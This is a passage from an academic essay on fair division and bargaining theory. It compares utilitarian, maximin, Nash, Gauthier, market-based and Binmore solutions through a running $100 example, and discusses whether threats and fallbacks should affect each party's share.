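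In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one example, a person in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi added that someone who followed the principle could never cross a street.

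The example is a good argument against maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already distinguished that rule from maximin as a standard for distributing goods, and given reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule.

In another of Harsanyi's cases, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. If the worst-off has priority, the cancer patient gets the drug. Harsanyi thinks both utilitarianism and common sense favor giving it to the patient who would recover. Rawls can answer that his principles are meant for a society's basic institutions, not for a doctor's choice between patients. But that answer limits how much maximin can contribute to a general standard for settling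 conflicts, including one between A and B.

Rawls's deeper complaint was that utilitarianism treats some people merely as means to the good of others. Harsanyi thought this applied Kant's phrase too broadly. He took it to mean using another person's body or abilities without proper concern for that person's interests. He argued that denying a patient a drug because someone else would benefit more is different, since the patient has no prior property right in the drug.

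This defence is weaker when someone has a prior claim. If A earned the $36, an observer who doesn't care whose it is might divide it between A and B even when there is no deal. Harsanyi's reply to Rawls would not cover that case.

### When impartial rules disagree

Even people who agree to ignore fallbacks can reach very different divisions. Suppose x dollars gives B a utility of √x and A three times as much, 3√x, that these utilities can be compared, and that both fallbacks are $0.

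| Division (A / B) | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Lower utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 / $10 | 28.5 | 3.2 | **31.6** | 3.2 | 90 |
| $50 / $50 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 28.3 | 7.1 | **150** |
| $10 / $90 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19.0 | **9.5** | 90 |

The sum of utilities is largest when A gets $90, because A gets more utility than B from the same amount of money. Maximin gives A only $10, because that is enough to make A as well off as B. The Nash product still gives each of them $50, because it doesn't depend on the scale of A's utility.

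Maximizing the sum of utilities gives A $90, which is hard to accept if B gets less from money because of an illness. Maximin gives A $10, which is also hard to accept, since moving dollars from A to B takes far more utility from A than it gives B.

Prioritarians seek a position between the two by giving extra weight to gains for people who have less. Maximising the sum of the square roots of the two utilities gives A about $67.5. Maximising the sum of their logarithms, which favours the worse off more strongly, gives each person $50. This is the Nash division, because the sum of the logarithms is largest where the product of the utilities is largest. With both fallbacks at zero, the Nash solution therefore also maximises an impartial welfare function. The two traditions give different answers when A's fallback rises and the bargainer measures A's gains from that new level.

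If the utilities represent preferences between gambles, giving priority to the worse off can favour an option that everyone likes less. Suppose A and B each have utility equal to the square root of the money they receive. Adding the square roots of their utilities in each outcome favours a sure $16 each over tossing a coin for the $100, although both would rather toss.

### Sacrificing one person

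Maximising total utility can also mean ruining one person. If a thousand people each gain 1 unit of utility and one person loses 500, the total rises by 500. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs. Sophists, Economists and Calculators* illustrates the problem with Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the permanent misery of one child.

Priority weighting makes such a sacrifice harder to justify but doesn't rule it out, because a large enough number of small gains can still outweigh the child's suffering, whatever fixed extra weight it is given. Maximin does rule it out, but it also rules out a policy that helps everyone else enormously and leaves the worst-off person very slightly worse off.

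Harsanyi defends individual rights through rule utilitarianism, which chooses general rules by their utility and then judges acts by those rules. He argues that a society is better off when people have rights that others may not violate for mere expediency, except in extreme emergencies. A rule that permitted sacrificing people would put everyone at risk of being sacrificed, and they would spend their lives guarding against it. This is a plausible reason for most rights, but it is less convincing for Omelas, where everybody except the child knows they are safe.

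Rawls gives stronger protection by placing equal liberties ahead of any economic gain, so they limit what a society may choose before anyone adds up benefits. But rights can clash even with unanimous preferences, as Sen showed with a dispute over a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at having to read it even more. If each may decide about his own reading, Lewd will read the book and Prude won't, even though both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

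A defender of rights can reply that some preferences shouldn't count, including preferences about what other people read. The Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that this requires judging what the preferences are for, which is impossible under a rule that uses only rankings.

### Voting and Arrow's theorem

Voting avoids the problem of measuring utility because voters only have to rank the options. But it has its own difficulties when people vote on how to divide something. Suppose A, B and C have $100 to share and decide by majority vote. Each votes for whichever division gives them more money.

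| Vote | Winner | Who votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) against (0, 60, 40) | (0, 60, 40) | B and C |
| (0, 60, 40) against (40, 0, 60) | (40, 0, 60) | A and C |
| (40, 0, 60) against (50, 50, 0) | (50, 50, 0) | A and B |

The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. Adding more proposals doesn't remove the cycle, because for any division of the $100, two people can outvote a third who has a share and split that share between themselves. For example, an equal division loses to (50, 50, 0).

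Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, and set some modest conditions for them. The rule should work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, so should the group. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person should decide every comparison regardless of what the others want. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions.

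Some ways around the theorem weaken one of its conditions. If the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting doesn't produce cycles. This may be realistic for choosing the level of a tax, but not for dividing money among three people who all want more. The Borda count instead gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking, which lets other options affect the comparison between two.

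With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, so the divisions in the table tie with 3 points each. If we add an equal division as a fourth option and give 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the equal division comes last with 3 points, while the original divisions get 5 each.

That is a poor result for a standard of fairness, and it happens because a ranking contains so little information. The voters rank an equal division third, but each prefers it to getting nothing. If all three have square-root utility on a common scale, the equal division has a total utility of 17.3, compared with about 14.1 for each of the others. It is also the best division under maximin.

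Neither the sum nor maximin is subject to Arrow's theorem, because both use comparisons between people that his framework excludes. The economist Hammond calls this exclusion Arrow's crucial assumption. If people's gains can be compared, the theorem is a reason to use more information than votes provide, but if they can't, it is a serious obstacle to any impartial rule for cases like this.

### How power returns

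Suppose a chair has the group vote first between (50, 50, 0) and (0, 60, 40), and then between the winner and (40, 0, 60). If everyone votes for the option they prefer, (0, 60, 40) wins the first vote and (40, 0, 60) wins the second, which gives C $60. The chair could get any of the three options chosen by saving it for last, and so has much more power than the others even though all three people have equal votes.

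B can get $50 instead of nothing by voting insincerely. If B votes for (50, 50, 0) in the first round, that split wins with A's support and then beats (40, 0, 60) in the second. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule picks a single winner and at least three options can win, it either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

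Welfare functions are just as easy to exploit if people report their own utilities. When A and B are alike, A can raise the utilitarian award from $50 to $90 by claiming to benefit three times as much from money. Under maximin, A would get $90 by claiming to benefit only a third as much. An impartial rule therefore needs evidence about people's interests that doesn't come only from those who gain by misreporting them. Bargaining has the same weakness, since bargainers also bluff, as B could under the Nash formula.

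The choice of voters and weights can also give some people more power than others, so a vote isn't necessarily impartial. If C has no vote, A and B can take everything, but they must bargain over how to split it because neither has a majority alone. If A has three votes while B and C have one each, A can take the whole $100.

Defenders of aggregation reply that these faults violate its own standard. Equal votes and equal weights give critics a clear basis for objecting when C is excluded or A has extra votes, but a bargaining rule is working as intended when it gives more to the person with the better fallback. The same reply applies to the agenda, since a group can choose the order of votes by lot or let every member make proposals.

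Equal votes still allow two people to take everything from the third. In a group with changing alliances, the loser can sometimes break up the majority by offering one of its members a better deal, as C does by proposing (0, 60, 40) to B. This is bargaining within a voting system, and what each person can demand depends on who else will form a majority with them. Such bargaining doesn't protect a permanent minority that nobody wants as a partner.

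A right to a minimum share would help. If everyone must receive at least $20, the worst a majority can do to C is (40, 40, 20). But a majority that can set the minimum can also lower it. A constitution can prevent this by requiring unanimous consent for any change. C could then block a lower minimum, but A could also block a higher one, and the existing minimum would become the fallback for any negotiation over a new one.

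## The middle view: bargaining from a corrected starting point

One can reject the $76.2 and still accept the Nash formula. On this middle view, a bargaining rule is a fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, but those gains should be measured from a morally justified baseline rather than from whatever A and B would have if the talks failed. Theorists have proposed several such baselines, which lead to very different divisions of the $100.

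### A common worst state

In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed the Nash social welfare function. It multiplies people's gains together, as Nash did, but measures them from an "origin", a state that is among the worst imaginable for every person. The origin need not be Nash's fallback, which is what would happen if people failed to agree.

Kaneko and Nakamura assume that people's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, and they place four conditions on the social ranking. It must follow any unanimous preference. It must stay the same if people's names are exchanged. Its ranking of two outcomes may depend only on how people compare those two with each other and with the origin, whatever the outcomes are called. It must also be continuous, without sudden jumps. The only ranking that meets all four conditions orders outcomes by the product of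 people's gains over the origin.

The main step is easy to see with two people. Suppose one outcome gives A and B gains of 1 and 6, and another gives them gains of 2 and 3. B's unit is arbitrary, so we can divide B's gains by three. The outcomes become (1, 2) and (2, 1), which are mirror images, so an anonymous ranking must rank them equally. The same rescaling works for any two outcomes with equal products. If one outcome has a larger product, it ranks higher by unanimity, because it is better for both people than some outcome that ties with the other one.

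For the $100, a natural origin is a state in which A and B have no money, not even A's $36. The product is then the same as when both fallbacks are $0, so the best division is again $50 each.

A common zero does not always produce equal shares, however. If B's utility were proportional to money while A's remained the square root, A would get only $33.3, so the person who is more averse to risk still does worse. The shares also depend on which state is set as zero. Suppose both have square-root utility, but the worst state also includes losing one's home, which would put A 5 units of utility below having no money and B only 1 unit below. A's share falls from $50 to about $38.4, because keeping the home now counts as a gain, and A's gain is larger. Somebody has to decide how bad the worst state is, and A and B would have reason to disagree.

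### Removing gains made at another's expense

Gauthier's correction is narrower. He lets people start from what they have, minus whatever they gained by making others worse off. His proviso, adapted from John Locke and Robert Nozick, forbids people to better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's, unless they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. A person's position is worsened if it is worse than they could have expected in the other party's absence. Pushing somebody into a river therefore violates the proviso, but failing to rescue somebody who fell in does not, because they would have been in the water anyway.

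Under the proviso, A's share depends on where the $36 came from. The table shows the results of applying both Gauthier's concession rule and the Nash formula to each corrected starting point.

| Source of A's $36 | Corrected start (A / B) | Gauthier's rule (A / B) | Nash (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earned all of it | $36 / $0 | $73.5 / $26.5 | $76.2 / $23.8 |
| A earned $20 and took $16 from B | $20 / $16 | $52.3 / $47.7 | $52.4 / $47.6 |
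| A took all of it from B | $0 / $36 | $26.5 / $73.5 | $23.8 / $76.2 |

Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would insist on the proviso, not that they must accept it as an added moral requirement. His reason is that a bargain that reflects coercion is likely to last only as long as the coercion does. In his example, masters offer to free their slaves in return for continued voluntary service. Both sides would gain compared with slavery, since the masters would no longer pay for guards and the slaves would no longer be punished. But once the slaves were free, they would have no reason to go on serving, because only the masters' power had made those terms look acceptable.

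This is a good argument against expecting such agreements to last. But it gives a master who can keep his power much less reason to give it up, so it does not show that everyone would rationally accept the proviso.

The proviso also does not correct for luck. If A inherited the $36, or earned it through a rare talent, A has not worsened B's position, and the award under Gauthier's rule is still $73.50. The test is also hard to apply when people have always lived under the same laws and institutions. Nobody knows what a factory worker would have had without the factory's owner, or without any property owners.

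### Equal shares as the starting point

A more demanding correction gives everyone an equal claim to all the resources at the start. If money is the only resource, this settles the division, because A and B each begin with $50 and have nothing to trade. But with several goods and different tastes, both can often do better than an equal split by trading.

The best-known way to get there is competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which the economist Hal Varian proposed in the 1970s. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes it as giving everyone the same budget in imaginary money, then adjusting prices until each person buys their favourite affordable bundle and nothing is left over. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because each person could have bought it and chose not to.

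Suppose A and B are dividing some land and a supply of water. A values all the land at 80 points and all the water at 20, while B values them at 60 and 40. Each has a budget of $1. The market clears when all the land costs $1.20 and all the water costs $0.80. A spends the whole dollar on five-sixths of the land. B buys the remaining sixth for $0.20 and all the water for $0.80.

When people with linear valuations like these trade in a competitive market with equal budgets, the equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximise the product of their utilities, measured from having none of the goods. This gives Nash's formula a justification that doesn't depend on threats or fallbacks.

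But equal budgets are not the same as a bargain in which an equal split is the fallback, and the difference can be large.

| Method | A's share of the land | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of both goods | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Nash bargain from the equal split | 73% | 58.3 | 56.3 |
| Equilibrium from equal budgets | 83% | 66.7 | 50 |
| Largest total | 100% | 80 | 40 |

In the market, A gets the whole benefit of trade. B buys some of both goods, so the prices have to match B's valuations, and at those prices B gains nothing by moving away from an equal split. If the two bargain with the equal split as their fallback, B can hold out for part of the benefit. Someone who wants to correct the starting point by dividing resources equally therefore still has to choose between the market and bargaining, since both begin from equality and leave no one envious.

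### Dividing things that cannot be split

Equal division becomes harder when people are sharing items that can't be split, such as furniture or jewellery. If two people want one painting, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other, whatever rule they use. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that when each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items in it, maximising the product of utilities gives a division that is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. The second property means that if you envy someone, removing a single item from their bundle would end your envy.

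The reason is similar to the percentage argument for the Nash solution. If you would still envy the other person after any such removal, then transferring some item to you would raise your utility by a larger percentage than it would lower theirs, even allowing for the size of the change. The product of your utilities would rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

The guarantee has had a practical use. In January 2016, one of four brothers dividing more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture wrote to Spliddit, a free website for fair division. He had tested it with three people and five items, all of equal value to everyone, and it gave one person three items and the others one each. At the time, when stricter standards were impossible to meet, the site gave each person a guaranteed minimum and then maximised the total value. The total is the same for 3–1–1 and 2–2–1, but the product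 is larger for 2–2–1 (2 × 2 × 1 = 4) than for 3–1–1 (3 × 1 × 1 = 3). Spliddit switched to maximising the product in May 2016.

Later results make the formula look less arbitrary. *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) shows that, among rules that maximise the sum of some function of each person's utility, only the Nash product, which corresponds to summing logarithms, always guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, extend this to rules that maximise any function of people's utilities, whether or not it is a sum. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) also weakens the requirement, showing that no other rule of this kind passes in every case even if we may remove ten items, or any other fixed number, before checking for envy.

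A stricter standard requires envy to disappear whichever item we remove, even the least valuable. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) proves that maximizing the Nash product meets this standard when items have at most two possible values, but can fail when there are three or more.

All of these results suit an inheritance, where the heirs have equal claims to the furniture. They do not help decide whether A's $36 belongs in the common pool.

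### Bargaining behind a veil of ignorance

In Binmore's version, the bargainers know what A and B have, but they negotiate as if neither knew which of the two they would turn out to be. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, traces this habit to food sharing. Two foragers who agree to share on bad days don't know in advance who will come home with nothing, so each has reason to care about the unlucky one. He thinks people first applied this reasoning within families and later extended it to strangers.

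The terms they choose depend on whether anyone can enforce them. If an outside authority can, Harsanyi's argument applies, and the parties agree to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, even though one of them may do badly once they learn who they are. Without an enforcer, the person who does badly has no reason to accept the result. The economist Robert Sugden, in a reply to Binmore's lecture, explains that each party in the model can demand a fresh start after learning who they are. Only terms that neither would want to reopen survive, so both must gain equally by the standard their society uses to compare them.

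Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, writes this condition as

(A's gain) / w_A = (B's gain) / w_B.

The numbers w_A and w_B are "social indices", which represent how worthy people in that society consider A and B to be. Gains are measured from the existing state of affairs, however it came about. If the indices are equal, A gets $88.4 of the $100 and B gets $11.6, which is the equal-gains award. B gets more if B's index is higher.

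Binmore thinks these indices come from culture and that philosophers cannot choose them. He argues that social evolution gradually changes them until they produce the same division as the Nash solution. In this example, that happens when B's index is about 1.79 times A's. A then gets $76.2, which people regard as fair, although the two would have agreed on the same amount by bargaining openly with the power they have.

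The norm can still affect the split when circumstances change. Suppose the pot grows to $200 while the fallbacks and the indices stay the same. The old standard of fairness would give A about $120.6 and B $79.4, while a new bargain would give A $134.8 and B $65.2. B therefore benefits from the old standard for as long as it lasts, but on Binmore's account the standard will eventually adjust to the new balance of power.

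Binmore acknowledges this, saying that fairness norms help to balance power but do not replace it. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, points out how far this is from Rawls. Rawls's veil excludes status and power, but in Binmore's version they re-enter through both the starting point and the indices, so an outcome he calls egalitarian can be very unequal.

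It is also uncertain whether people reason this way. Binmore's main evidence is that hunter-gatherer societies from the Kalahari to Greenland shared food very equally, and that people in psychological experiments divide gains in proportion to worth. Sugden replies that people can acquire rules of fairness without imagining a contract. Drivers at a crossroads let whoever arrived first go first because they expect others to do the same, and they come to see breaches as unfair. Learning rules this way would explain many everyday norms more simply than a bargain behind a veil.

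Even if Binmore's history is wrong, his model raises a serious problem for the middle view, because it suggests that a corrected baseline needs something to keep it in place. Behind the veil of ignorance, bargainers with an enforcer end up with a form of aggregation, while those without one slowly return to terms that reflect their actual power.

### Choosing the reference point together

All these proposals require someone to specify a baseline. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) tries to do without one. In its example, two roommates share the only apartment in town and must agree on rules about cleaning, cooking and guests. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together somehow, so "no deal" doesn't describe any particular outcome.

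Vartiainen's solution selects two feasible outcomes at once, a settlement s and a reference point r. It chooses the pair that maximises

(s_A − r_A) · (s_B − r_B).

He proves that only this method satisfies versions of Nash's four axioms extended to cover both choices. For a given reference point r, s is the ordinary Nash solution. Like Kaneko and Nakamura's origin, r is a bad outcome that the parties could end up with, but here the formula determines it.

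If every division of the $100 is possible, including those that waste money, the reference point is zero for both people, because any higher value would reduce the product, and each person gets $50. But this assumes that A could be left with nothing. Vartiainen requires the roommates' rules to be self-enforcing, and under the same requirement here, no outcome can leave A with less than the $36 that A can keep alone. The reference point then moves to $36 for A and nothing for B, and A again gets $76.2. The method doesn't require us to name a fallback, but A's power can still affect the settlement through the decision about which outcomes are feasible.

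### Does the bargain add anything?

The philosopher Brian Barry and the economist John Roemer pressed an objection that applies to every version of the middle view. If morality has to fix the baseline, the moral argument has already settled the main question of fairness, and the bargain may add nothing. The two stages are also in tension. A self-interested person has a reason to bargain from the actual fallback, while a person who cares enough about justice to give it up may not need a bargain.

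The $100 example gives this objection considerable support. Under the Nash formula, correcting the baseline can lower A's award from $76.2 to as little as $23.8, depending on how much of the $36 A took from B. For the starting points in the table above, switching from the Nash formula to Gauthier's rule changes the award by less than $3. If both start from nothing, both rules give the same award.

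Roemer also argued that the baseline cannot be stated in terms of utility alone. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, discusses Roemer's example of Andrea and Bob, who enjoy corn differently because their endorphin levels differ. If endorphins count as a resource, an equal division has to compensate Bob for being worse off. If everything that affects enjoyment counts, equal resources become equal welfare, and Roemer proved a theorem to this effect. He concluded that a theory of justice must consider which goods are being divided as well as the utility they provide.

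Scanlon thinks the theorem's axioms assume that only utility matters, but he agrees with the conclusion. A religion may burden its followers with guilt and so lower their utility. He argues that society owes them the freedom to practise it, but that it would be odd to compensate them for the guilt. A formula that contains only utilities cannot capture this distinction, so somebody has to make it before the calculation starts.

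Defenders of the middle view can reply that a fair baseline often leaves a lot undecided. In the land and water example, the equal split guarantees each person 50 points. From there, A could gain up to 16.7 points if B gained nothing, or B could gain up to 12.5 if A gained nothing. The argument for starting from equality doesn't settle which of these outcomes, or which one in between, is fair, so some further rule has to divide the gains.

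Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* gives a moral reason to use the Nash formula for this purpose. The argument relies on a weak condition of impartiality, named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Under this condition, a proposed award is unfair if some other feasible outcome, with the two people's gains swapped, would give each of them more. The award is unfair because it is worse than that other outcome once we ignore who gets what.

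This condition compares A's gains with B's, and a judge may not know how their units compare. The judge can still choose an award that meets the condition on every possible scale. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only one that does this and doesn't depend on the scales. The Nash award meets the condition because it has the largest product of gains. Swapping an alternative's two gains leaves their product unchanged, so an alternative that beat the award after the swap would already have had a larger product.

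The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Gauthier's rule matches for two people, can fail this test. In a case adapted from Mariotti, it gives the two parties gains of 779 and 692, although gains of 725 and 800 are possible. Swapping the second pair gives 800 and 725, each higher than the corresponding gain in the first pair.

Mariotti's result answers the claim that the formula adds nothing, but it relies on impartiality rather than on what two people would agree on if they haggled. A critic can ask why impartiality should apply only to gains above the baseline and not to everything A and B end up with. If A earned the $36, a reasonable answer is that this money is already A's and only the rest is in dispute. If A has it by luck, that answer is much less convincing, and the critic can fairly ask for $50 each.

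## First dispute: whether fallbacks and threats should affect shares

The critic who asks for $50 each thinks B shouldn't get less because A can manage without a deal. So far, A's fallback has been a fixed sum that came from work, luck or theft. But people can also change what will happen if talks fail, for instance by threatening to hurt each other. Anyone who lets fallbacks affect shares has to decide whether threats may affect shares too.

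### Threats in Nash's later model

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the bargaining problem to situations where the parties can threaten each other. Each party first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The parties tell each other their threats and then bargain. The two threats determine the threat point, and the Nash solution divides the gains over that point.

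Suppose A and B can share 100 units of utility and transfer them one for one. If they don't reach an agreement, each gets 20. An agreement creates 60 more units, which the Nash solution splits equally, so A and B get 50 each.

Suppose A can commit to an action that would leave A with 10 and B with −30 if they fail to agree. Their combined fallback would be −20, so an agreement would gain them 120 units, or 60 each. A gets 10 + 60 = 70, and B gets −30 + 60 = 30. The threat gains A 20 units, although carrying it out would make A 10 units worse off.

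If a and b are what A and B would have at the threat point, then

A's share = (100 + a − b) / 2.

A therefore wants to maximize the difference a − b, and B wants to minimize it. A's threat would reduce A's payoff by 10 units and B's by 50, so it raises the difference by 40 and A's share by half that amount. A threat that hurt A more than B would lower A's share. The choice of threats is a pure conflict, although both parties gain from the bargain that follows.

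B may also be able to make a threat. Each cell in the table shows what A and B would have if the talks failed, followed by the bargain they would reach.

| | B walks away | B retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **A walks away** | 20 and 20, so 50/50 | −10 and 10, so 40/60 |
| **A attacks** | 10 and −30, so 70/30 | −30 and −40, so 55/45 |

Threatening to attack gets A more whatever B threatens, and threatening to retaliate does the same for B. They agree on 55/45, and neither carries out its threat. But if each had to spend 5 units preparing its threat, A would end up with 50, the same as without any threats, and B with only 40. The threats would also make a breakdown much worse for both.

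All of this depends on A being committed to the threat. Once talks have failed, A would rather walk away with 20 than attack and get 10. If B knows that A is free to choose at that point, B has no reason to concede anything, and the bargain returns to 50/50. Nash's model assumes that the parties must carry out their threats, whereas in Rubinstein's solution a threat has no effect if the player would not want to carry it out. In real conflicts, something would have to bind A in advance, such as a reputation to protect or a penalty for backing down.

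### The pianist and the trumpeter

The philosopher Braithwaite (1955) used similar reasoning to give moral advice. In his example, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live next door to each other and can hear each other play. They need a fair way to divide the evenings.

Braithwaite gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke gets. Suppes's (1958) review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* explains the method, which builds on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa. The utilities below fit the story and produce exactly Braithwaite's division.

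| What happens in an evening | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility | Matthew's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 | −5.75 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 | −1.5 |

1. Find a common unit. Braithwaite considers two strategies for each man, which may involve playing at random on some evenings. A prudential strategy guarantees the player the highest minimum, and a counter-prudential one puts the lowest possible limit on what the other man can get. He assumes that switching from the first to the second benefits both men equally if the neighbour stays prudential. With these utilities, the switch is worth 2.21 to Luke and about 2.76 to Matthew on their own scales, so one of Luke's units counts as 1.25 of Matthew's.
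2. Work out Matthew's relative advantage in each outcome, which is his utility minus 1.25 times Luke's.
3. Treat the relative advantage as the stake in a contest that Matthew wants to maximise and Luke wants to minimise. Each does better by playing, whatever the other does, so the result is that both play, and Matthew's advantage is 0.75.
4. Find the efficient arrangement with the same relative advantage. Both men prefer taking turns to the noise of both playing. If Matthew has 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke has 17, Matthew's average advantage is again 0.75.

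Matthew gets more because he dislikes the noise less. He would rather have both of them play than neither, while Luke prefers silence. If they swapped these preferences and nothing else changed, the same method would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17.

Nash's formula gives Luke even less. With both men playing at once as the starting point, it gives Matthew 13 of every 14 evenings, because just listening to Matthew would be a large improvement for Luke over the noise. If the starting point were silence instead, Luke would get about 31 percent of the evenings. So most of Luke's loss here comes from the prospect of both men playing at once, which neither wants. With these utilities, Matthew would rather listen to Luke than play over him, so playing over Luke is a real threat that would hurt Matthew too.

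Suppes admired Braithwaite for applying mathematics to a moral problem but doubted the common unit. The defence of that unit depends almost entirely on the geometry of the possible outcomes, and Suppes saw no clear reason why geometrical symmetry should influence the two musicians' decision whether to accept the arbitrator's advice.

### Objections to threat advantage

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected to the result itself. He changed the example so that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Braithwaite's analysis would then imply that it is fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls concluded that "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how amoral egoists might behave.

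Rawls argued that Braithwaite goes wrong by starting from a particular conflict and accepting everyone's preferences and positions as given. In Rawls's procedure, people first agree on the principles for judging complaints, knowing that these principles will also apply to future conflicts they cannot foresee. Matthew might like a rule that gives more evenings to whoever minds noise less. But he would have to accept the same rule if a drummer moved in on the other side, even though he could then lose nearly all his evenings.

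This explains why Matthew would hesitate to propose the rule, but someone who expected to be the tougher party in most future conflicts could still favour it. Rawls limits this possibility by assuming that people are roughly equal in power, so that none can dominate the others. His later veil of ignorance removes it, because people behind the veil don't know who is tough.

A defender of threat advantage can reply that Rawls has not said what is wrong with it. Bargaining power affects wages, house prices and treaties, and many people accept the results. If morality is meant to let people with conflicting interests all gain from cooperation, its terms may have to reflect what each could do without the others. On this view, Rawls has to explain how morality can benefit everyone and still ignore differences in bargaining power.

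In the 100-unit example, A and B both gain from either a 50/50 or a 70/30 division, whether we measure from the 20 that each gets by walking away or from the 10 and −30 that they get if A carries out its threat. The idea that everyone should benefit therefore permits either division, and something else has to justify the extra 20 units that A gets from the threat. A prediction that A will hold out for those units is no reason to think A should have them.

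The disagreement reflects two conceptions of justice that Brian Barry distinguished, mutual advantage and impartiality. Allan Gibbard suggested a third, fair reciprocity, and Rawls said it was what he had in mind. Cohen (1995), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, doubts that it is distinct, because he thinks we have to choose between the other two again when we ask why people should reciprocate on fair terms.

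Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls, in his later work, explicitly measured mutual advantage from an equal division, not from people's present holdings in an unjust society. Measuring gains from present holdings would carry past injustices forward, because those injustices partly explain why some people can hold out longer than others.

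Otsuka also shows that rejecting threat advantage rules out one starting point but doesn't determine the final division. Suppose an equal division gives two groups 10 each, one arrangement with incentives gives them 20 and 14, and another gives them 30 and 12. Both groups prefer either arrangement to equality. Rawls would choose 20 and 14, because moving from there to 30 and 12 would help the better-off group but harm the worse-off group. But if we compared equality with 30 and 12 first, we could equally object that moving to 20 and 14 helps the worse-off group but harms the better-off group. Otsuka concludes that the order of the steps can't justify Rawls's choice, and instead defends it by considering how much better or worse off particular people could have been.

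Barry (1979) objects to Braithwaite on different grounds, arguing in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter* that the proposed solutions all distribute utility when they should distribute opportunity. If Luke and Matthew have equal claims to use the evenings, how much each suffers from noise doesn't determine how many evenings he should have. One way to respect such claims would be to give each man half the evenings and let him play, stay silent or sell some to his neighbour.

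That proposal would stop Matthew from getting extra evenings because he tolerates noise, but it also ignores suffering that may matter. If Luke had a medical condition that made the trumpet painful, equal evenings could be unfair to him. Someone would have to decide whether his condition gave him a claim to more silence, and they couldn't settle that by looking at his threat point or by dividing the evenings equally.

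Amartya Sen objected that very low wages are not fair just because workers accept them to avoid starvation. This objection applies even when nobody makes a threat. For example, the employer might leave the workers alone if they refused.

### Where a fallback comes from

Rawls, Barry and Sen objected to different sources of bargaining power. A's $36 can come from several sources, and the case against counting it is much stronger for some sources than for others.

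Threats are the easiest case. A useful test is whether A would still take the threatened action if B had nothing to offer for stopping it. In the 100-unit example A would not, because A would lose 10 units by attacking, and the attack's only purpose is to extract a better deal. Counting such threats rewards people for their power to do harm and encourages them to acquire more of it. B could fairly complain about the 70/30 division even if A never attacked.

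Rawls's drummer passes this test, since he would play anyway. He is not threatening Luke, although Rawls uses the word "threat" for his advantage. Their dispute is about whether a person has a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and Krier's bargaining agents would need a political decision to settle that question. The drummer can ask Luke to pay for silence only if he has the right to play.

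People disagree more about luck. If A found the $36 in the street, A has not wronged B, and Gauthier would let the money count, but Rawls would not. According to Otsuka, Rawls says in his later statement that wealth, native endowments and threat advantage can't be the basis of political justice. Anyone who agrees has to reject A's advantage even though nobody did anything wrong. The objection to threats doesn't depend on a view about luck, so people who disagree with Rawls can still condemn A's attack in the 100-unit example.

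Even if A is entitled to keep the $36, it doesn't follow that A is entitled to use it to get most of the added $64. The Nash solution gives A $8.20 more than an equal split of the added money would, because B has nothing and is more afraid of a breakdown. So a poor person gets less than an equal share because they are poor.

Sen's objection is most convincing here. Most views of fairness treat need as a reason to give someone more, or as irrelevant, but the Nash solution with square-root utility gives a needier person less. A defender can correctly reply that A and B differ only in their fallbacks, and that equal amounts of money are not equal gains in utility. But this reply does not help B, who would get only $11.6 if the gains in utility were equal.

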